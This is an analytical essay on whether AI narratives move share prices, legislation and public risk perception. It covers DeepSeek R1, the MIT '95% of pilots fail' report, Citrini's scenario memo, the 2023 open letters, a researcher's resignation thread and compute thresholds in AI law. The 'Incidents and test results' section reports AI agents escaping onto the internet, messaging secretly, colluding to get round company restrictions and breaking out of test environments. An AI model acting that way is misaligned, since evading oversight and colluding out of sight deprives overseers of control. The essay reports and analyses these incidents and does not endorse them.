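An event study compares a share's move with the move that the wider market would predict. Researchers first measure, over several months before the event, how strongly the share responds when the market rises or falls. Suppose it normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day a story spreads, the market falls 1% and the share falls 6%. The expected fall is 1.2%, which leaves 4.8% unexplained:

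unexplained move = −6% − (1.2 × −1%) = −4.8%

How unusual a 4.8% move is depends on the share. If the typical size (standard deviation) of its unexplained daily moves is 2%, then 4.8% is 2.4 times that, and a bell curve predicts a move at least that large about four times a year. A journalist who looked for a story on each of those days would probably find one. If the typical size is 1%, chance is a poor explanation, although real share prices have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

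The effect of stories that spread slowly is harder to test because random price moves accumulate. The usual variation over four days is about twice as large as over one, so the same 4.8% fall spread over four days would be unremarkable for the first share.

The calculation also cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together. When that happens, researchers have to look at which shares moved, since a story about chips should hit chip makers and a new tariff should hit importers.

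### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. People described it as proof that a Chinese laboratory had matched the best American models for a tiny fraction of the cost, which implied that the world would need far fewer AI chips.

Some of this was easy to check. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. But the training cost was DeepSeek's own figure. The company put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and analysts soon questioned the number. Stanford estimated that GPT-4 cost $79 million to train.

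DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure on 27 December, but share prices did not fall until a month later. By then outsiders had tested R1, and DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%, and the company lost about $590 billion in value. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%.

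Assume, roughly, that Nvidia usually moved twice as much as the market and that the market left about 3% of its daily movement unexplained. The market's fall would then account for a 3% drop in Nvidia, leaving 14% unexplained, nearly five times the usual size. The 14% is probably too low an estimate of the story's effect, because Nvidia is itself part of the market. The S&P 500 was worth roughly $50 trillion, so Nvidia's loss alone accounts for more than a percentage point of the index's fall, and subtracting the index removes part of the effect.

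Because companies were reporting earnings that week, Taboga treats the figures as descriptive, not as effects of the release. But the pattern of losses fits the story about chips well. An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, while Meta, which buys chips, rose 1.9% and Amazon rose slightly.

The investors who sold Nvidia seem to have been wrong about what would follow. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens to 58 trillion in 18 months. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. The investors may still have been right that each task would need less computing, but they could not have known how many more tasks there would be.

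Taboga compares this with July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performed almost as well as the best models and was priced similarly. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5%, over a period that also included war news and a wider fall in chip shares. This time Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while the rival Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Investors apparently distinguished between a story about cheaper AI and one about an additional competitor.

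### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, August 2025

In August 2025 newspapers reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report marked "preliminary" from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The GenAI Divide* draws on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. None of these is a random sample of companies. If the 5% success rate came from the interviews, it would represent two or three organisations.

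The figures also describe something different from the headline. Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, a summary, gives the stages that organisations had reached:

| Type of tool | Evaluated | Piloted | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built for a company's own tasks | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| General tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot | Not given | More than 80% | About 40% |

The 5% is a share of all organisations, most of which never ran a pilot of a custom system. Among those that did, one in four put a system into use. For general tools, the rate was about one in two. The same summary gives 5% as the share of pilots that earn millions, and 95% as the share of organisations that saw no measurable effect on profit. These are three separate quantities. An organisation that cannot yet measure an effect on profit has not necessarily failed.

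The numbers changed again in the press. Fortune (2025) reported on 18 August that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, and described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, which does not match the report's own account of its method. A day later, a second Fortune article covered a finding that received much less attention. Workers at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. The report studied adoption and impact. It did not test whether the models were weak, though people cited it as evidence that they were.

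NANDA also stood to benefit from the report's explanation of the failures. The report attributed them to tools that do not adapt, and NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents that can learn (Virtualization Review, 2025).

On Tuesday 19 August, Nvidia fell about 3.5% and the S&P 500 about 0.6%. On the assumptions used for January, Nvidia's unexplained fall was 2.3%, less than the usual daily variation. The data-analysis company Palantir fell more than 9%, but a short seller, who profits when a share falls, had just called its shares overpriced. Sam Altman had told reporters a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI. Prices rebounded that Friday after the head of the US central bank hinted at lower interest rates. The report may have contributed to the fall, but an event study cannot distinguish its effect from ordinary variation.

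### Citrini's memo from 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Its first part, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, while the dismissed workers stop spending. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

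The essay has the features that Shiller thinks help a story spread. It contains invented headlines about real companies, and a product manager who loses a $180,000 salary and ends up driving for Uber. It starts from a real improvement in AI coding tools in late 2025, but nobody had measured the collapse in jobs it describes.

The S&P 500 fell 1% on Monday, February 23, 2026, with some of the largest losses among software and cybersecurity companies (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

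The Citrini essay was only part of the reason stocks fell, because investors had other news to react to. President Trump had raised global tariffs to 15% (Alarcon, 2026, *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*). Investors had also been selling software shares since 30 January, when Anthropic released plugins for office tasks such as sales and marketing. On 12 February, ten days before the essay, the S&P 500 fell by 1.6%, a larger drop than the one people blamed on Citrini (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*).

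IBM's shares fell 13.1% that Monday. If IBM normally moves in line with the market, about 12 percentage points of that fall are unexplained. The essay may not be the cause, because Newsquawk, a market news service, linked the fall to a separate announcement by Anthropic.

Payment companies provide better evidence. The essay argued that AI agents would shop for the cheapest way to pay and avoid card fees, and it named Mastercard and American Express. Payment companies were among Monday's biggest losers, even though Anthropic's plugins had nothing to do with cards and a tariff on goods should hurt importers more than card networks. The essay probably moved those shares. A stronger test would compare the companies it named with similar ones it left out.

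The timing is harder to interpret. The essay had been online since Sunday, but *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 opened flat and briefly rose before falling. Traders may have needed the morning to hear about the essay from each other, or something else may have started the fall.

Within days the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises its evidence that advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. The firm also argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would need so much computing that its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. The job figures show that the crisis had not started, but they are weak evidence about 2028. The essay's market crash is set in November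 2027, so its main predictions can't be checked yet.

### Why companies invest without being sure

A fall in share prices does not by itself stop a data centre from being built, because construction takes years and the largest builders can pay for much of it from their own profits. Stories can change investment on that scale only if they affect which opportunities managers think they can safely pass up.

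Google's Sundar Pichai told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. This reasoning can justify investment even to a manager who doubts the optimistic story. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that demand for AI will grow enough to fill a new data centre. If it builds and demand falls short, it loses $30 billion. If it doesn't build and demand does grow that much, it loses customers worth $60 billion. The expected loss is $18 billion from building and $24 billion from waiting, so the company builds even though it thinks demand will probably fall short.

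The result depends on the $60 billion figure, which nobody can measure in advance. A story in which one company will win the AI race makes that figure larger, so it can raise spending without changing anyone's view of what the models can do.

Flynn and Sastry's finding that optimistic companies hire more suggests that the tone of company reports is related to real decisions, but there is less research on talk about AI in particular. Wilbur Chen and Suraj Srinivasan counted words about digital technology, including AI, in the annual reports of American companies outside the technology industry. Companies that used more of these words had higher market values than their peers, but only limited gains in performance. Tania Babina and colleagues instead measured AI investment by the number of employees with AI skills, and found that companies that invested more between 2010 and 2018 grew faster.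 Hiring specialists costs more than adding a paragraph to a report, which may explain why hiring is more closely related to growth.

Neither study shows that hearing a story makes a company spend more. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar companies, only some of which had competitors that had just begun to promote their use of AI, and track what each company spent over the next few years.

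### The Bank of England's warning

Companies increasingly borrow the money they spend on AI, so a change in the story can affect lenders as well as shareholders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, about half of it from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). These companies' debts and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion, which is much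 more than they have borrowed because it includes leases, promised purchases and guarantees (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

Financing is circular when a supplier pays for its customer's purchases. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's processors. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the developer later earns enough from its users, the deal was an ordinary investment. If not, the chip maker loses both its sales and the value of its shares in the developer.

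When a supplier owns part of its customer, it is harder to tell how much demand is independent of popular stories about AI. In January 2026 Microsoft reported about $625 billion in contracted future sales, about 45% of it from OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake. A signed contract is normally good evidence of demand, but this one depends on OpenAI's revenue continuing to grow very fast.

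The Bank said that AI investment had supported global growth and that recent market falls had spread little, and it did not predict a crash. It was concerned that financing could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. Those expectations had just swung sharply. The S&P 500 fell 8.6% in the week of 16–20 November, and BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) lists concerns about data-centre spending, official scrutiny of Nvidia's accounting and new limits on chip exports. Prices had partly recovered by the time the Bank reported.

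### Companies that claimed to use AI and did not

Some businesses have raised money or found customers by claiming to have AI that did not exist, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, announced its first penalties for AI washing. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000. Delphia had said it used AI to analyse its clients' data and choose investments, but it had not built such a system.

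In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had told investors that the system removed the need for human order-takers, when people were still handling most of the orders. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million. Saniger had told investors that AI completed purchases on the app. According to the charges, the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

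If the charges are right, the Nate case shows that a story can attract investment even when the company has none of the capability it claims. A few cases cannot show how common this is, because regulators find only some false claims and choose which to pursue.

The cases are of limited use against hype because each concerned a statement about what a product was doing at the time, which investigators could compare with company records. American law gives listed companies considerable protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings. A company that wrongly predicts its AI will answer every call within two years usually cannot be punished, though it could be for falsely claiming that the AI already does.

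### Are investors simply following the revenue?

A simpler explanation of the boom is that investors have noticed how much money AI is earning. OpenAI and Anthropic passed a combined $100 billion of annualised revenue in July 2026, ahead of forecasts, and Nvidia's sales nearly doubled in a year. People who bought AI shares because they expected revenue to grow quickly were more accurate than most forecasters.

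Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence of user demand than they appear, because they come from other companies that believe in AI. AI developers' revenue is a better measure of what users will pay, although some of their customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money.

Revenue can also beat the forecasts and still fall short of what the spending requires. If companies spend $5 trillion over five years on equipment that lasts five years on average, they need about $1 trillion a year to recover the cost, before paying for electricity, staff and interest. That is ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. Google, Microsoft and others earn money from AI too, so the gap is smaller, but the developers' revenue would still have to grow very fast for several years. Britain's railway investors of the 1840s were also right about growth, but lost money because it came later than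 they had assumed.

Revenue and stories probably both affect investment, over different periods. Rising revenue helps explain why companies could raise so much money in 2026, but it cannot explain why Nvidia's shares fell 17% on one Monday, when its sales had not changed over the weekend.

### What a fall in prices shows about capability

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to make, and AI's capability is only one influence on those profits. In the three episodes, prices fell for nearly opposite reasons. Investors sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because good AI had apparently become cheaper to build. In August, sellers who believed the 95% figure thought AI was not useful enough to companies. In February 2026, investors sold shares in payment and software companies because they feared AI would be too capable.

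A fall in share prices does not show that AI has stalled, because competition, higher interest rates, export limits or an accounting investigation can each lower prices while models improve. The Riemann hypothesis proof appeared on Friday 20 November 2026, at the end of the worst week for American shares in 18 months. The Bank of England, in the same report that warned about AI's finances, wrote that the most advanced models had continued to become more capable, particularly AI agents.

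A fall in share prices could still affect later capability, because if lenders withdrew, developers would have less money for processors and progress might slow a year or two afterwards. Investors can also learn of a problem before the public does, for example that a new model has disappointed its first customers. A fall would be good evidence of this if it followed a specific test result, hit that model's developer harder than its rivals, and came on a day with no other important news.

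## Do AI stories move laws and governments?

A share price can fall within hours of a viral essay, but a bill takes months to draft and often years to pass, and by then legislators have usually moved on to other issues. If stories affect laws, they probably do so mainly by helping or hindering proposals that already exist.

The political scientist John Kingdon described how proposals become policy in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on American health and transport policy. Specialists in both fields spent years revising their favourite proposals and waiting for a chance to get them adopted. Now and then a disaster, an election or a swing in the public mood made politicians willing to act, and for a short time a proposal that was ready could go through.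 Kingdon called this period a policy window. It closes when attention moves on or when officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

Advocates often attach an old proposal to whatever problem is in the news. Supporters of federal money for urban public transport first said it would reduce traffic jams, then air pollution, and, during the oil shortages of the 1970s, fuel use.

Kingdon's account is easy to fit to any law in hindsight, because there is nearly always an earlier draft and a recent event. A stricter test is to compare what officials had drafted before a story spread with what they did afterwards, then look for other events that could explain the difference. If the same text moved faster, the story changed at most the timing. If officials added a provision that nobody had drafted before, the story may have changed the content.

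### The letters of 2023

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Within a year, Britain had hosted a summit on AI risk and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The two open letters that Bareis links to the peak of the apocalypse story appeared before the summit and the order. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published the first on 22 March 2023, asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety published the second, a single sentence about extinction, on 30 May. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

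British policy changed the most. On 29 March the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no immediate new law. In April it described its new taskforce on large models as a way to help Britain build and adopt them. On 7 June, a week after the second letter, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. By then the taskforce was testing models for dangers, and Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The white paper had included no plans for the summit or the institute, so British policy changed in substance even though Parliament passed no law.

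Much of the American order, which Biden signed two days before the summit, built on earlier government work. In October 2022 the White House had published principles on discrimination and privacy in automated systems. In January 2023 NIST finished a framework for managing AI risk that Congress had ordered two years earlier. ChatGPT seems to have sped up these parts of the order without changing them much.

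The order's section on powerful models required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications), and to share the results of their safety tests. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, so officials already thought of computing power as something to control, but they had never used it to decide which models needed scrutiny. In a passage that drew less attention than its call for a pause, the first open letter had called for governments to track "large pools of computational capability" and require watermarks on AI output. The order has provisions on both, but the resemblance does not prove influence, because the White House's advisers and the people who signed the letter had been reading the same research.

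Fiction may have played a small part too. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI and found more to worry about. The film came out in July 2023, and the White House said that month that it was already working on an executive order, so the film cannot have been the order's origin.

In both countries, the events of 2023 changed the content of policy as well as its timing. It is unclear how much the letters contributed, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the first one and officials could try the model themselves. The pause, which was the letters' main request, did not happen.

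### GPT-5 and the plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and did not see it. On the first day, a fault in the feature that chooses which version answers made the model look worse than it was. Subscribers who missed an older model persuaded OpenAI to bring it back. Within a week, The New Yorker published an article headlined "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

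Officials quickly used the disappointment to dispute predictions of rapid AI progress. On 9 August David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were performing at similar levels and that none had pulled ahead by improving itself. His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved.

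The test results showed continued progress rather than a plateau. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier. That implies a doubling time of six or seven months, close to the average since 2019 but slower than in the preceding year, so it was reasonable to conclude that progress had returned to its older pace. The improvement over GPT-4 disappointed people partly because OpenAI had released several better models in between, each with less fanfare.

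The policies that the plateau story supported predated it. Congress considered a ban on state AI laws in the spring, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. In mid-July, the White House agreed to let Nvidia resume selling a restricted chip in China. By then, DeepSeek had already convinced many people in Washington that the American lead was thin. On 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which favoured light regulation and exports of American technology. None of these policies changed in substance because of GPT-5.

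The story may have helped politicians put off stricter rules, but this is hard to confirm because a decision not to act usually leaves no draft to compare. The clearest counter-example is California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September, seven weeks after the release. Its sponsors had been working on it since January. The Lighthill report of 1973 did more damage to AI's standing with government, but the research council that commissioned it also controlled the funding.

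The plateau story did not visibly change the content of any rule, and the evidence that it changed the timing is weak. It mainly gave officials a new argument for what they already wanted.

### A resignation with 169 million views

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

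Other researchers had said similar things to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026. For Coxon's thread, he writes of "over 100 million accounts", but X counts how often it displays a post, and one person can add several views. Nobody outside X knows how many people read the thread.

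Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), had publicly said Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Ted Lieu's reply closely fits Kingdon's theory because he used the thread to argue for a bill that already existed. He called the thread "exhibit number 739" for passing the AI Kill Switch Bill (Gilmour, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills*).

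The bill that people most often connect with the thread is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. They had announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. The sources for the announcement are *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, and a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The table compares them with accounts of the finished bill in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

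| Provision | Announced 3 September | Unveiled 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Pause on advanced AI | Until a new regulator has set safety rules | The same |
| New regulator | Cabinet-level agency with an expert board | Department of Artificial Intelligence with an expert board |
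| Review of models | A review process, without details | Companies submit plans before development and need approval before release |
| Dangerous abilities named | Resisting shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks | Helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, modifying its own functions |
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | 20 years |

Both columns have the same structure. The later version is more detailed, as expected of a finished bill compared with a summary, and some differences in wording may come from the reporters. The only addition that resembles Coxon's main worry is the mention of systems that modify their own functions, but people in the field had been discussing self-improving AI for years. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar had made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. If that becomes law, there will be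 a stronger case that the thread influenced its content.

So far, the visible effects have been on timing and support. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, though Cappelletti does not say when they decided to. On 18 September Newsom ordered California's government to speed up an existing law on independent oversight of AI companies, which changed the date but not the law itself. Maryland governor Wes Moore announced a plan four days later. Both are possible presidential candidates, and the congressional elections were less than two months away. Sanders and Casar's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and has not become law.

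Polls do not show a jump in public concern about AI that can be credited to Coxon. Before his thread, a Reuters/Ipsos survey had found that 64% of Americans did not think it a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and Gallup had found at least 71% opposed to one near their home. After it, AP-NORC reported in October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, but the two 64% figures can't be compared because the questions were different. Fear of the larger danger also predated the thread, since 61% told Reuters/Ipsos in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. Anthropic's repeat survey in September can't separate the effect of the thread from that of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution.

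Lichtenberg thinks opposition to data centres had prepared the audience. That opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, after Sharma's warning had come out. Lichtenberg's explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after the fact, and one success among several similar warnings is not enough to test it.

### The charge of orchestration

On 15 September, a week after the thread, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) described critics' accusation that Moskovitz was behind a coordinated campaign of alarm. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which pays for much of the research and advocacy on AI risk. The next day, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported Sacks's suggestion that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

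There is some evidence of planning. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups beforehand and asked them to spread the thread. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination", but thinks Coxon was sincere and doubts that anyone involved expected such a large audience.

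The evidence against a marketing stunt is stronger. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He also accused the company of acting irresponsibly, which would be unlikely in a marketing stunt. But giving up the shares only counts against a financial motive. Campaigners with other aims could still have helped him, and a person can believe a warning and still plan its publicity carefully.

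The order of events is ambiguous too. Coxon's thread cannot have been a pretext for writing the superintelligence bill, since Sanders had already announced it. A campaigner could still have timed the resignation to support the bill. Messages between Coxon, the groups and congressional offices from before 8 September could show whether this happened, but nobody has published any.

Sacks had made the same charge before the Coxon thread. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A month later Fortune (2025) reported his claim that Open Philanthropy's money had reshaped the American debate. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the same poll found similar shares in Canada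 (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), and a campaign aimed at Washington is unlikely to explain Dutch opinion.

Opponents of regulation are organised too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* describes a political network with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others to oppose AI rules in the 2026 elections. The Center is a party to the dispute, having organised the 2023 statement on extinction, but the network announced its plans openly. Money on both sides can explain why each story has promoters, but not why this thread drew about 28 times the audience of Leike's.

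### Incidents and test results

Sanders gave a different reason for his bill. According to his office's release of 3 September, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet on their own in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that OpenAI's models had attacked the research platform Hugging Face, and that models at Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their test environments. On 10 August, four weeks before Coxon resigned, Sanders wrote to the heads of all three companies asking them to pause (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). On 3 September, a Democratic and a Republican representative announced a milder bill on the safe use of AI agents, the Stop Rogue AI Act (Common Dreams).

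In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, already justified it by "the safety of humanity". The wish for a pause therefore came before the summer's incidents, much as plans for public transport came before the oil shortage. Sanders's proposals for a ban on superintelligence, a new department and rules on systems that resist shutdown came after the incidents. The incidents are more likely than Coxon to have changed the content of his proposals, although the models' mathematical results that summer and the approaching election could also explain the change.

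In the spring, a less sympathetic government had changed course because of test results, without a viral post. The White House had been citing GPT-5 as proof that AI progress had plateaued. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was skilled at finding security flaws, and in May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Commerce Department early access to their models for testing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that the department had removed the word "safety" from the name of the body in charge less than a year before, and describes the new mood as resembling "a mild panic".

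The change had limits. Fortune (2026) reported on 22 May that Trump had been considering an executive order in response to Mythos but put off signing it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, telephoned him to object. A strong test result had made government action more likely, but three well-connected opponents were enough to delay it. The NSA's order on encryption in December likewise followed the companies' private disclosures, which officials had seen but the people spreading the RSA rumour had not.

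Incidents can't be fully separated from stories, though, because most legislators learn about an incident from someone's retelling. Sanders's release quotes one agent's message as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", a memorable line that makes the agents sound like conspirators in a film. Lambert interprets the same events as programs pursuing their assigned task in ways nobody had foreseen. A reader of his newsletter objected that investigators had found the agents knew the attack was out of bounds. Both interpretations accept that the attack happened, but a legislator who starts from Sanders's is more likely to ban a kind of system, while one who starts from Lambert's is more likely to demand better security at the laboratories.

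### Laws that count operations

The clearest case of a story changing the content of rules is the computing threshold above which AI models face extra requirements. The 2023 order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later that year, use the same figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Neither the Commission's original 2021 draft nor the version that member states agreed in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, had a threshold, although the latter already had rules for general-purpose AI. Negotiators added the threshold during 2023.

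Behind these numbers is a story that bigger models are the dangerous ones. It began with good evidence. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error in predicting text fell steadily as they used more computation to train it:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the number of operations. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% drop. The formula describes error in predicting text. A law based on it also assumes that lower error brings more capability and that more capability brings more danger. Both are often true. But the formula itself assumes that the training method stays the same, and methods have improved quickly.

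In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about sixfold each year. If that rate held for the three years after Biden's order, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 by October 2026, a 216-fold reduction. The newer model would fall far below all of these legal thresholds, yet be at least as capable as the models the order was meant to cover.

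On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computation had usually been too high. Outsiders cannot check his figures, and Anthropic has an interest in how governments define the models they regulate. If he is right, a rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed some of the strongest models in the world.

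The consequences differ by law. California's definition also counts the computation developers use for later adjustments to a model, which could put some models over the threshold. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold still has to publish a general safety plan, but the reports the law requires before each release would not cover a model that stayed below it. Europe's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

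Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who support the thresholds, argued in 2024 that computation should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up only afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies the paperwork. Newsom made the case against thresholds when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same 10^26 figure but required much less. If the filter picks out too many models, officials can let the harmless ones go. Kaplan's statement is a more serious problem for Heim and Koessler's argument, because a model that the filter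 misses gets no closer look.

Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, which avoids this fault. But someone has to decide what counts as matching people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", the phrase in the September summary. Claude Fable 5.2 already matches freelancers on many of the Remote Labor Index's projects, so under that wording the new department would have to rule on whether selling it was a crime.

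## Do AI stories distort the perception of risk?

Opponents of strict AI laws, including David Sacks, say alarming stories have made people more afraid than the danger warrants. Judging that claim requires a standard for how much fear is warranted, and critics mostly use measured harm, expert estimates, or consistency with how people treat similar risks. All three work poorly for harms that have not happened yet.

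### What makes a fear distorted

Measured harm is a good standard for judging familiar dangers. Accident records show that someone who is more afraid of flying than of driving the same distance has the risks backwards. A new danger has almost no record, so the lack of past harm is weak evidence that it is safe. If AI had a fixed 53% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of four years passing without one. The chance also changes over time, because developers release stronger models every few months.

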